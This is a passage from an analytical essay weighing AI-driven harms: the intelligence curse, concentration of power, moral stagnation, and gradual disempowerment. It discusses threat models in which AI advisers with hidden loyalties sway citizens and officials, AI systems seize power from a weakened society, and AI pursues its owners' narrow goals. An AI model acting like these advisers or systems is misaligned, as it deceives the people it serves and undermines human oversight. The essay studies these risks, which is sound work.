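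Some research on oil supports the comparison. The Carnegie Endowment (2000), an American foreign-policy institute, describes how resource income becomes concentrated among governments and a few businessmen and weakens the incentive to invest in education, because an economy built on mines or wells offers little reward for moderate schooling. Drago's argument depends on a very similar step.

The broader claim that resources make countries poorer has weaker support. *Resource curse*, a Wikipedia article, cites a 2016 review in which about 40 per cent of studies found that resources slow growth, 40 per cent found no effect and 20 per cent found a benefit. The case for a curse looked weak once the reviewers allowed for differences in method and for journals' tendency to publish striking results. But the review was about growth, and an economy can grow quickly while its government neglects most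 of the population, so the intelligence curse could be real even if resources don't slow growth. *Montezuma's Revenge*, a thesis on three decades of this research, describes the harms as indirect and conditional, and finds that they do not simply increase with the size of the resource.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much the effects of resource wealth depend on local conditions. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, have had long-serving autocrats, and later received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the oil comparison to argue for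 taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens. It claims that most people in Oman are abjectly poor too, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in child mortality there.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think rulers' fear of revolt explains the difference. Autocrats with oil money tend to spend it on themselves unless a credible threat pushes them to share it. Democracies have done better. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion.

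For established democracies, then, the oil record is mostly reassuring. Drago and Laine reply that AI is worse than oil. Oil runs out, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and AI could replace those people. It could also help a government detect and crush the kind of revolts that forced some autocrats to share. They may be right, but their argument depends entirely on what AI will be able to do, and evidence about oil cannot support it.

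AI may also be harder to tax than oil. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) links the resource curse to income that governments can collect easily and to high initial costs, which encourage state ownership. Frontier AI also has high initial costs, but private companies own most of it, and they can move their profits or their next data centre abroad more easily than anyone can move an oil field. If governments failed to tax these companies, power would go to the owners rather than to the state. Strengthening the state would help in that case, but it would do harm if the power had gone to the state.

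### Whether voters would stop it

A person's vote counts just as much after they stop being productive. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court them. Barak relies on this in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* when he argues that a permanent underclass is "not tenable" while the United States remains democratic. He sees few people in either main party who believe in unrestrained markets on principle, and dislike of AI is a rare issue that unites voters of both parties. A government under pressure from these voters could probably afford to help, because AI that changed the economy so much would also make it grow.

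Barak makes a good case that extreme inequality does not lead to oligarchy by itself. An underclass could last only if most people lost their political power before their income, or at about the same time. Barak considers that a serious possibility for several reasons. The laws that limit government power were not written for AI that can identify people in anonymous data, watch a whole population or make millions of important decisions automatically. The executive branch has also adopted AI much faster than legislatures and courts. An agency that can review a million cases in a week could finish an unlawful operation before a judge had heard the first complaint. And if only a few people can use the most advanced models, they may gain political advantages that the majority cannot match.

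*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes elections as a control that works in both directions. Voters limit what a government can do by removing it from office if it ignores them, but the government can also limit voters, for example by restricting free speech. AI could tip the balance toward the government if the government has better systems than the public. Elections held every four years also put much less pressure on a government if AI transforms the economy and the army within two years.

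Barak's optimism and his worry are therefore compatible. Voters who keep their power would probably refuse to become an underclass, so anyone who would lose from that refusal has a motive to weaken them first.

### Interfering with what people can know

Voters also have to notice what is happening. 80,000 Hours lists several developments that could prevent this, and only some of them involve a deliberate plot. AI companies and governments may keep their strongest systems secret, for good or bad reasons. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that slightly favour the companies that built them, perhaps only because nobody checked how training affected the advice. And a group with much better AI could run a separate persuasion campaign for each member of Congress, offering money and help with re-election.

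Hadshar illustrates these dangers with an invented story. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The government fears that China will catch up, so it puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models, which run on Apex technology, predict economic collapse and Chinese dominance if the merger fails. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from the merging companies, and hear that the merger is in the national interest. The president drops the plan to block it. By 2035 the executives could openly seize the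 council, but they don't need to because every major decision already goes their way.

In this story each route makes the others easier. Wealth brings seats on the council, and the seats bring control of information, which protects the wealth. The story also depends on nobody having strong AI from another source. A university, a foreign company or a newspaper with an independent model of similar quality could check the council's forecasts and publish the result. Hadshar regards interference with knowledge as the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it could lead to extreme power concentration on its own. AI persuasion may not be powerful enough, since people may already be fairly good at resisting manipulation.

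### Competition between developers and between states

Competition between AI developers would make most of these steps harder. A company with close rivals can't charge monopoly prices, and its rivals have the skill and the motive to look for hidden loyalties in its models. Customers would also have access to strong systems of their own. Hadshar accepts that power may well stay distributed if there is no intelligence explosion, or if one stalls and lets slower companies catch up. Plotters might also hesitate to use an AI system that could turn on them.

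Competition between AI companies protects people from any one company much better than it protects them from their own government. A president who wants obedient AI officials can buy them from whichever company is willing to sell. If only a handful of companies lead the field, a government can also bring them under one authority, as it does in Hadshar's story. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites figures showing that three companies handled 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. That is far from a monopoly, but three companies are few enough for a government to bring together.

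Rivalry between states can both limit and encourage the concentration of power. As long as several countries have strong AI, no group can rule the world just by taking over one government. In the past, military competition also gave rulers a reason to look after their people, since an educated and loyal population made a stronger army. If AI supplies the military strength, that reason disappears. Competition might even discourage states from supporting their citizens, because a state that taxed AI heavily to do so could fall behind one that didn't. Rivalry also pushes states to deploy AI weapons before testing them properly, and gives them an excuse for secrecy and central control.

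Barak also worries about the outcome of this rivalry because he thinks a world dominated by China under its present regime would not be free. He wants the United States and its allies to build more computing power, energy and industry. That might prevent an authoritarian state from dominating other countries, but it would not stop an American government from using the same AI systems against its own citizens.

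### Judging the odds without precedents

No government has ever been able to run its army and civil service without people, so there is no record of how often governments that can do this become dictatorships. The nearest evidence is the history of coups and democratic decline. Democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship, and coups in mature democracies hardly ever happen. But plotters in the past needed many helpers, and AI could change that.

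The record remains partly relevant because courts, rival politicians, regional governments and a free press restrain rulers even when nobody goes on strike. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated influence alone does not establish that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Hadshar's profile offers possible explanations, such as undetectable loyalties and elections too infrequent to keep up with AI, but so far these rest mostly on reasoning rather than evidence.

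Without a base rate, small disagreements about each step add up to a large one. Suppose that a government automates most of its coercive power, that a small group gains control of the systems, that nobody stops the group in time, and that its rule then lasts. These probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Government automates most of its coercive power | 50% | 70% |
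| A small group gains control | 20% | 40% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 30% | 50% |
| Its rule lasts | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 1.5% | 9.8% |

The pessimist and the sceptic differ by no more than 20 percentage points at any step, but the pessimist's total is more than six times the sceptic's. The table covers only one route, and others would add to both totals. Hadshar gives no figure but says the probability is high enough to be very concerning, though far from a certainty.

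The case for putting power concentration first depends more on severity than on likelihood. Small groups with unchecked power have committed some of the worst crimes in history. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, when a Vietnamese invasion ended their rule. A regime with automated armies and industries might never fall. Strikes would not hurt it, and an uprising would have to fight machines. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes indefinitely after the dictator died. If the regime ruled the whole world, no foreign army could remove it either. This would be a case of lock-in, where a set of rulers or values becomes dominant and very hard to displace.

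Even a 2 per cent chance of such an outcome would be an enormous expected harm if future generations count fully. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration and, in September 2025, of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. But many more people work on democracy and corruption in general, and some of their work would also help against an AI-assisted autocrat.

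Hadshar considers two reasons the outcome might be less terrible than this suggests, but does not find them very convincing. Autocrats repress people partly because they fear losing power, so a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to censor or torture. AI could also make everyone rich if the ruler allowed it. But people who are willing to seize power are unlikely to be unusually kind, and a secure ruler has no need to keep a promise once it becomes inconvenient.

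A kind ruler could do lasting damage too. When many people share power, at least some of them are likely to question inherited values, and they may persuade others to do the same. A small group might impose its current beliefs without examining them. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A ruler who wanted to find out what is right might encourage more moral reflection than would otherwise happen, but that reflection would draw on a much narrower range of lives and opinions.

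## The case for putting moral and cultural stagnation first

A society can preserve its moral blind spots without a dictator. Athenian citizens debated politics openly for generations while they owned slaves, and historians know of no movement among them to abolish slavery. People who put stagnation first fear that a rich, peaceful and free society could be doing something just as bad today, and that AI will give it enormous power before it recognizes the wrong. They also fear that AI will weaken the habits of argument and judgement through which people discover such wrongs.

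### Wrongs that nobody notices

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that Western societies are probably committing a great wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing, more like killing or enslaving people than insulting them, that happens on a huge scale and for which much of society shares responsibility.

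Williams argues partly from history. Almost every past society oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, tortured prisoners or exploited foreigners, and many of those responsible thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are correct, his generation was the first to find them obvious, and it would be a coincidence if that generation had also got everything else right.

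Williams also argues from the number of possible mistakes. Suppose people are 95 per cent sure that each of 15 practices, such as mass imprisonment or the neglect of world poverty, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is:

> 0.95^15 ≈ 0.46

That leaves a 54 per cent chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe. This figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the judgements were all right or all wrong together, the chance would be only 5 per cent, and if no two of the practices could both be catastrophes, it would be 75 per cent. Williams thinks some of the possibilities do exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But one culture shaped all 15 judgements, which makes them more likely to be right or wrong together. His "more likely than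 not" is therefore shaky, although even a 5 per cent chance of a wrong on this scale would be disturbing.

Caution offers little protection against moral mistakes, because avoiding one often risks making the opposite one. If a human fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year for decades. If a fetus has no moral standing, American culture has pressured huge numbers of women into accepting life-changing burdens for no good reason.

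### The cotton gin argument

A useful technology can make an existing wrong much larger. *“Cotton Gin” AI Risk*, a forum post, uses the example of the cotton gin, which Eli Whitney invented in 1793 to separate cotton fibre from its seeds. Cheaper cleaning made cotton far more profitable, so planters in the American South grew much more of it, and no machine could yet pick it. The enslaved population of the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Yet an opponent of slavery might have welcomed the invention because it spared enslaved people a tedious job.

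A labour-saving machine can increase the demand for labour, as some invented figures show. Suppose a bale of cotton takes 10 days to grow and pick and 30 days to clean, and the cotton gin cuts the cleaning to one day. Each bale now takes 11 days of work instead of 40. If a planter then produces ten bales instead of one, the total work rises from 40 days to 110. Total labour rises whenever output grows to more than about 3.6 times its earlier level.

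The post also claims that Whitney wanted to reduce slavery. That is doubtful, since he wrote to his father in 1793 about the labour his machine would save and the fortune he might make. But the argument doesn't depend on his intentions. It also differs from the argument about power concentration, because profits from the gin were no more concentrated than earlier plantation profits.

AI could do something similar to farm animals. A system that ran chicken farms with half the staff would spare people unpleasant work, but it would make chicken cheaper, and people would probably eat more of it. If chickens suffer on such farms, AI would add to the suffering without malfunctioning or giving anyone new power. One historical case can't show how often this happens, though, and mechanical cotton pickers later had the opposite effect in the same industry, removing most of the demand for field labour.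 The post offers no method for telling which uses of AI would resemble the cotton gin, and its author admits they have no clear answers.

### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, tries to estimate how much is at stake. His model has two factors:

> value of the future = chance of surviving × value achieved if humanity survives

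"Surviving" means avoiding any catastrophe this century that would leave the future almost worthless, such as human extinction or a permanent takeover by AI systems that pursue nothing of value. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future, with extinction counted as zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one at least as good as the best 1 in 10,000 of the ways things might go.

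MacAskill illustrates the model with an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a future that achieves 10 per cent of what it could:

| | Surviving | Flourishing | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | – |
| Surviving raised to 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Flourishing raised to 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Perfect flourishing would add 36 times as much value as certain survival. Raising flourishing from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. In general, if S is surviving and F is flourishing:

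> gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival = S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S)

This ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. It reaches 9,801 when surviving is at 99 per cent and flourishing is at 1 per cent. But someone who gave humanity a 10 per cent chance of surviving and expected a surviving society to achieve half its potential would get a ratio of one-ninth, and should work on survival. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely.

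He also thinks flourishing is more neglected. By his account, Americans would together pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, but hardly anyone would pay to spare people thousands of years from now a subtle moral mistake. He is least sure about tractability, and says that if his case fails, it will be on that point.

Even if the figures are right, not all of the 0.72 gain would come from preventing stagnation, because a lasting dictatorship would also reduce flourishing. MacAskill lists preventing concentrated power among the most promising ways to increase flourishing. His model supports putting stagnation first only if a free society would also fall far short of its potential and further moral learning could close much of the gap.

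### A narrow target

MacAskill puts flourishing, the value of the future relative to the best feasible one, at 5 to 10 per cent. Life in such a future need not be miserable, because he measures value by comparing gambles. If a future is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, then an 11 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is a better prospect than the certainty of the 10 per cent future. He and Moorhouse accept that this isn't intuitively obvious, and add that taking such a gamble with other people's lives might still be wrong.

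They ask readers to imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Such a society might still own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as ordinary software. It might ban some of the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. If it gave digital minds full voting rights, they could soon outvote humans because their population would grow faster, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. The inhabitants could approve of any of these arrangements without noticing what had been lost.

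One flaw can remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their average. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average of 0.74 but a product of only 0.07. If five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and about one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

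*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum reply, points out two weaknesses in this model. Factors between 0 and 1 cannot represent a future worse than extinction, although such futures are easy to imagine. The result also depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows how to count. With 100 factors, the average future would be worth less than one part in 10^30. The model explains how a single flaw could matter so much, but it can't support an estimate of 5 or 10 per cent.

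MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue from theories of value. If value grows in proportion to the resources a society uses well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because humanity could reach some 20 billion galaxies. Theories that put a ceiling on value avoid this result, but many are demanding in other ways. For example, if good and bad things count separately and each has a ceiling, bad things making up one part in 10^22 could be enough to spoil a future spread across all the reachable stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse find only a small family of theories that are easy to satisfy, and consider those implausible for other reasons.

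Anyone who cares mainly about people on Earth over the next few centuries can reject most of this argument. They would not consider a happy and free society a failure for leaving distant galaxies empty, so they would have to put flourishing well above 10 per cent. The case for putting stagnation first would then depend on particular wrongs, such as the treatment of animals or digital minds.

### Reaching the target anyway

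People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers worked out how to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore consider whether future people would reach a near-best future through self-interest, trade or moral agreement.

Self-interest has made the world much richer because trade usually benefits both sides. But it gives people no reason to create good lives that don't benefit them, or to treat digital servants well if mistreating them is cheaper. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that yield. So far, this is not encouraging evidence that great wealth will lead people to spend more on others once they have satisfied their own wants, though it might.

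Trade is more promising, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is the most likely route. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A small group with good values could therefore achieve a lot, but only if it had something to bargain with, and it probably wouldn't if a few people held all the power. Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless animal lovers handed over their resources. If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, spending 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst threats would make the future worse than nothing.

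Because nobody knows what the best future looks like, MacAskill argues for what he calls "viatopia" rather than a fixed ideal. A viatopia is a society with little risk of catastrophe, many moral outlooks and thoughtful decisions. It can correct its course as it learns, an ability it would lose if it stagnated.

### Moral skill and practice

AI could weaken this ability even in a society that valued it. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015) argues that technology could affect moral skills much as automation affected the skills of twentieth-century machinists and artisans, whose practical knowledge lost its economic value when machines took over the work that had trained them. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. She considers moral skills essential for developing practical wisdom and good character. Green,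 in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, applies her idea to AI that makes decisions for people, and defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

Suppose a court adopts an AI system that recommends sentences. Experienced judges can spot a bad recommendation because they have spent years listening to defendants and victims, weighing excuses and living with their own mistakes. They accept most recommendations because most are sensible. Judges who join the court later approve recommendations from their first day. They have the same legal authority to overrule the system, but they depend on it more because they have never learned to decide a hard case alone. Eventually nobody on the court can tell whether the recommended sentences are fair. Parents, managers and voters who rely on AI advice could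 lose the ability to judge it in the same way.

The comparison with manual skill is the argument's weak point. People have always taken moral advice from priests, elders and friends, and an adviser who asks good questions can improve someone's judgement. A judge who spends less time on routine cases could also think harder about difficult ones. Vallor allows that technology could build moral skills as well as erode them, but says that market and cultural forces are not pushing it towards building them. In the abstract for her University of Oslo lecture, *Reclaiming the Art of the Humane*, she asks which uses of AI could strengthen people's moral intelligence. Her claim is therefore conditional, and experiments on people who use AI can test part of it, but they can't easily show what would happen to a generation that had never made decisions without AI.

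Vallor's worry can come true without MacAskill's. If AI advisers gave everyone correct moral answers, society might treat animals and digital minds well while its members lost the ability to work out why. MacAskill could count that as a great success. Someone who thinks moral understanding is part of a good human life would still see a loss, and so would anyone who doubted the advisers would stay correct.

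### How excluded groups won their rights

People who put power concentration first explain moral progress by arguing that excluded groups won rights mainly when rulers needed or feared them. If they are right, AI that made those groups unnecessary to rulers would also end moral progress, and the best way to prevent this would be to protect the groups' bargaining power. People who put stagnation first give more credit to moral persuasion, so they worry more about how AI affects argument and conscience.

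Haiti is strong evidence that bargaining power helps people win rights. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, rebelled in 1791. Two years later French officials there abolished slavery, largely because they needed the rebels' support in a war against Britain and Spain, and France extended abolition to its other colonies in 1794. When Napoleon later tried to regain control, an army made up largely of former slaves defeated his troops. In Britain, Parliament gave more men the vote in 1832 after riots in several cities raised fears of revolution.

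The British campaign against the slave trade is the best evidence that persuasion can change moral practice. Enslaved people in the Caribbean could not vote in Britain, but about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the trade in 1792, and Parliament banned it in 1807. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire and to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly budget. Self-interest alone can hardly explain why taxpayers accepted this cost. Women in New Zealand also had to persuade an all-male parliament, which gave them the vote in 1893 after nearly 32,000 of them signed petitions.

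But pressure and persuasion usually worked together. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which helped convince Parliament that slavery had become dangerous to maintain. Britain then pressed other countries to give up the slave trade. Pressure can even change sincere beliefs. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government pressed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

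Groups that can't bargain at all offer a clearer test. Britain passed a law against cruelty to farm animals in 1822, which the animals had no power to demand. But factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. This fits the power view's account of history, because persuasion without bargaining power won animals some legal protection but didn't stop factory farming from growing to supply cheap meat.

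It also shows why sharing power among humans would not be enough, since chickens and people who don't yet exist can't strike or protest. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers could design digital minds that enjoyed servitude and never complained. If such minds have interests that count, only others' moral concern could protect them. The case for treating stagnation as a separate danger is strongest for these groups. It is much weaker for human workers and citizens, whose rights probably depend at least as much on their bargaining power as on moral concern.

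### Whose progress it would be

The claim that moral progress might stop depends on what counts as progress. The philosopher Michael Huemer sees the decline of slavery and torture as a sign that people are adopting objectively better values, according to 200 Proof Liberals' *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020). MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious. People raised with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. Values might look very different today if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they might not last once human labour lost its value.

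Many people would welcome less moral change. A religious conservative may see the loss of faith as the great moral failure of the age, while a socialist would point to inequality. MacAskill and Moorhouse use such examples to show that people of most outlooks see the present world as deeply flawed, but these people would disagree about which changes were improvements.

The best answer is to judge a society by whether it can still correct itself, rather than by whether its values move in an approved direction. Williams gives the example of the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to prevent a civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery. He argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have turned out to be wrong. Conservatives and socialists can both accept this reasoning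 if they admit that they could be mistaken, but it won't persuade anyone who is certain of being right.

Anti-realists, who deny that moral facts exist independently of what people think, may doubt that a whole society can be morally mistaken. Williams assumes that anti-realism is wrong and addresses his paper to fellow realists. MacAskill tries to include anti-realists by replacing "the correct view" with "the preferences I would have after ideal reflection". On that reading, a slave owner who would have rejected slavery after understanding his victims' lives was mistaken by his own standards.

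This defends only part of the argument. An anti-realist has a reason to keep reflecting on their own values but much less reason to want everyone else to do so, since other people could arrive at values the anti-realist would hate. Someone content with today's liberal values might even prefer to make them permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that if people's values would not converge, there is an argument for seeking personal power instead. They reply that people should mostly act as if values can converge, because one person's efforts would do far more good in that case.

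### Whether AI would speed up moral learning

AI might speed up moral progress rather than stall it. Many moral disputes are partly about facts, such as whether a punishment deters crime or whether fish feel pain, and AI could help settle them. It could also expose contradictions in people's beliefs and find arguments that no human has thought of. A society with such help might recognise its worst mistakes within years instead of centuries.

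MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make much more moral reflection possible, but they doubt that most people would act on the results. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Citizens could do the same with AI advisers. Even an honest adviser might fail to convince them, just as a modern visitor would struggle to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People may also prefer not to hear the truth about morality if it is strange or demanding.

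They may be too pessimistic about correcting the moral mistakes that matter most in the near future. People did not need a complete theory of value to oppose slavery, and they don't need one to decide that caged hens suffer too much. Ordinary facts and arguments can change minds on such questions, and AI could easily supply both, along with excuses for ignoring them. A meat company could use AI to argue that hens are content, and an AI company could train its models to deny that they have interests of their own. Whether AI speeds up moral learning therefore depends partly on who pays for the advice and whether its recipients can still recognize when an argument is convenient but weak.

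## The case that the harms cannot be ranked separately

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask which of the three harms is worst, because money, power and moral judgement are connected. Whoever pays for moral advice may also own a newspaper, lobby a government or employ half a town. Suppose an insurance company, the largest employer in a small city, replaces most of its staff with AI. The local newspaper loses subscribers and closes. The council, short of tax revenue, leaves its planning decisions to an AI system, and residents who want to know why their school is closing ask a chatbot from the same supplier. None of these changes is a catastrophe, but each makes the others harder to notice or reverse.

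### The polycrisis model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) builds a threat model from connections like these. He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that they will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He starts from the undramatic assumptions that many governments and companies still share power, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI system has limitless ambitions.

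Two harms that merely happen at the same time don't interact in Bales's sense. If unemployment alone would do 10 units of harm and disinformation alone would do 20, they interact only if the two together do more than 30. His main reason to expect this is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with any problem at all. He describes four ways it could happen:

- Inequality produces people who tried to join the elite, failed, and now want to overthrow it. Widespread resentment wins them supporters, and the unrest weakens the state.
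- Dealing with harm uses up money, staff and attention. Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks, and frequent AI-enabled attacks could overload a whole government.
- Rich people can buy private health care and live in gated communities, so the people with the most power to act have the least reason to.
- Disinformation and rapid change leave people unable to agree on what is going wrong.

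A society in this condition might have institutions too weak or divided to stop a small group from taking extreme power. Companies and governments, afraid of losing to rivals that relied on AI, might also give it so many decisions that nobody remained in control. The AI systems would then pursue the narrow interests of their owners, or easily measured goals such as GDP, at the expense of what people care about. Either outcome would be a catastrophe if it lasted. The polycrisis could also lead to catastrophe indirectly, by making it easier for AI systems to seize power from a society that had already given them much of it and could no longer organise resistance.

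Bales calls these routes to catastrophe speculative and doesn't claim that any of them is likely. He compares his work to NASA's studies of how a space mission might fail. He also sets aside AI's benefits and the interactions that would reduce harm, such as a dramatic AI accident that might lead to regulation that prevented other harms. He defends this by saying that harmful interactions should dominate in scenarios where things go badly wrong. But that is nearly true by definition, so it doesn't show how common such scenarios are.

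### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why the harms might share a cause. People steer economies, states and cultures deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But these systems have also served people because none of them could run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

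In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies sell to people who earn wages, and people earn those wages because companies need workers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Cultures depend on people too, since a belief or custom survives only if someone passes it on, and customs that ruined their communities tended to disappear. An ideology that AI systems could write, spread and act on would not need people to survive, so it could persist even if it ruined their communities.

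People might lose influence as AI replaces them, even while they grow richer. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of an economy worth $100 billion, and later 20 per cent of one worth $1 trillion. They would then direct $200 billion instead of $90 billion, but AI systems would direct most of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to obtain even food, land and energy, because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably.

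All three harms appear in this process. People's labour loses its value, the state stops depending on its citizens, and culture no longer develops under human direction. The last two harms take an unusual form. Power may end up with no human group, and the human part of culture would stagnate while culture as a whole may change faster than ever, since AI systems could invent and test new ideas very quickly.

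A loss in one area makes losses in the others more likely. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Governments under the intelligence curse can use AI to influence what voters believe. Automation can also speed up because people expect it. If students don't train for work they think AI will take over, employers will have fewer skilled people to hire and will buy AI instead.

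A remedy for one harm can also worsen another, which is a strong reason not to judge remedies one harm at a time. If a government supports unemployed citizens with taxes on AI companies, it makes up for their lost wages but gains economic power over people who no longer fund it. If it shields them from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they can read. Giving voters more direct power would help restrain the government, but would leave it more exposed to whoever shapes public opinion.

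The process could begin with people who keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose work no longer reflects the people's own values. If such teams outcompete people who work alone, a growing share of important economic and cultural work could move away from human values.

### Critics of gradual disempowerment

Being needed has never been enough to protect people. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them brutally. Kulveit and colleagues accept that economies and states have done terrible things, but argue that a system that relied on people would eventually collapse if it failed to meet their basic needs. The need to avoid collapse can't explain why people in today's democracies live so much better than enslaved people did. Other things must protect them as well, and some of these,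 such as laws and moral beliefs, might outlast the need for human labour.

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It disputes that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and well-aligned AI might do better. It also raises the possibility that people could deal with these problems as they emerged, which may be impossible with a coup or an AI takeover. A commenter on a forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* finds the argument for power concentration more robust than the argument that humanity as a whole would lose power. If owners and rulers stayed in control, gradual disempowerment would mostly be another route to concentrated power.

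Kulveit and colleagues respond that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful, yet lost ground to entrepreneurs. Today's owners could likewise lose control if those who insist on making their own decisions keep losing to rivals who leave everything to AI.

Everyone might see this coming and still fail to stop it, just as the companies in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model automate too much even though they foresee the result. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a forum discussion, one of the paper's authors says the main question is whether such collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and is unsure of the answer. Suppose several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement that humans had missed, or they might invent new kinds of threats and commitments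 that made a settlement impossible. Researchers could begin studying the question now by having AI agents of different abilities negotiate.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues describe plenty of feedback that speeds up the decline and hardly any that slows it. Jedlička finds the same fault in a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic damage and other harms slowly weaken a society until it collapses. People who lose their livelihoods often fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Countries also differ.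 The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China keeps tighter control over its companies. Jedlička therefore expects many branching paths instead of a single steady decline. Warnings about AI might even prove wrong because they provoke enough resistance to change its course.

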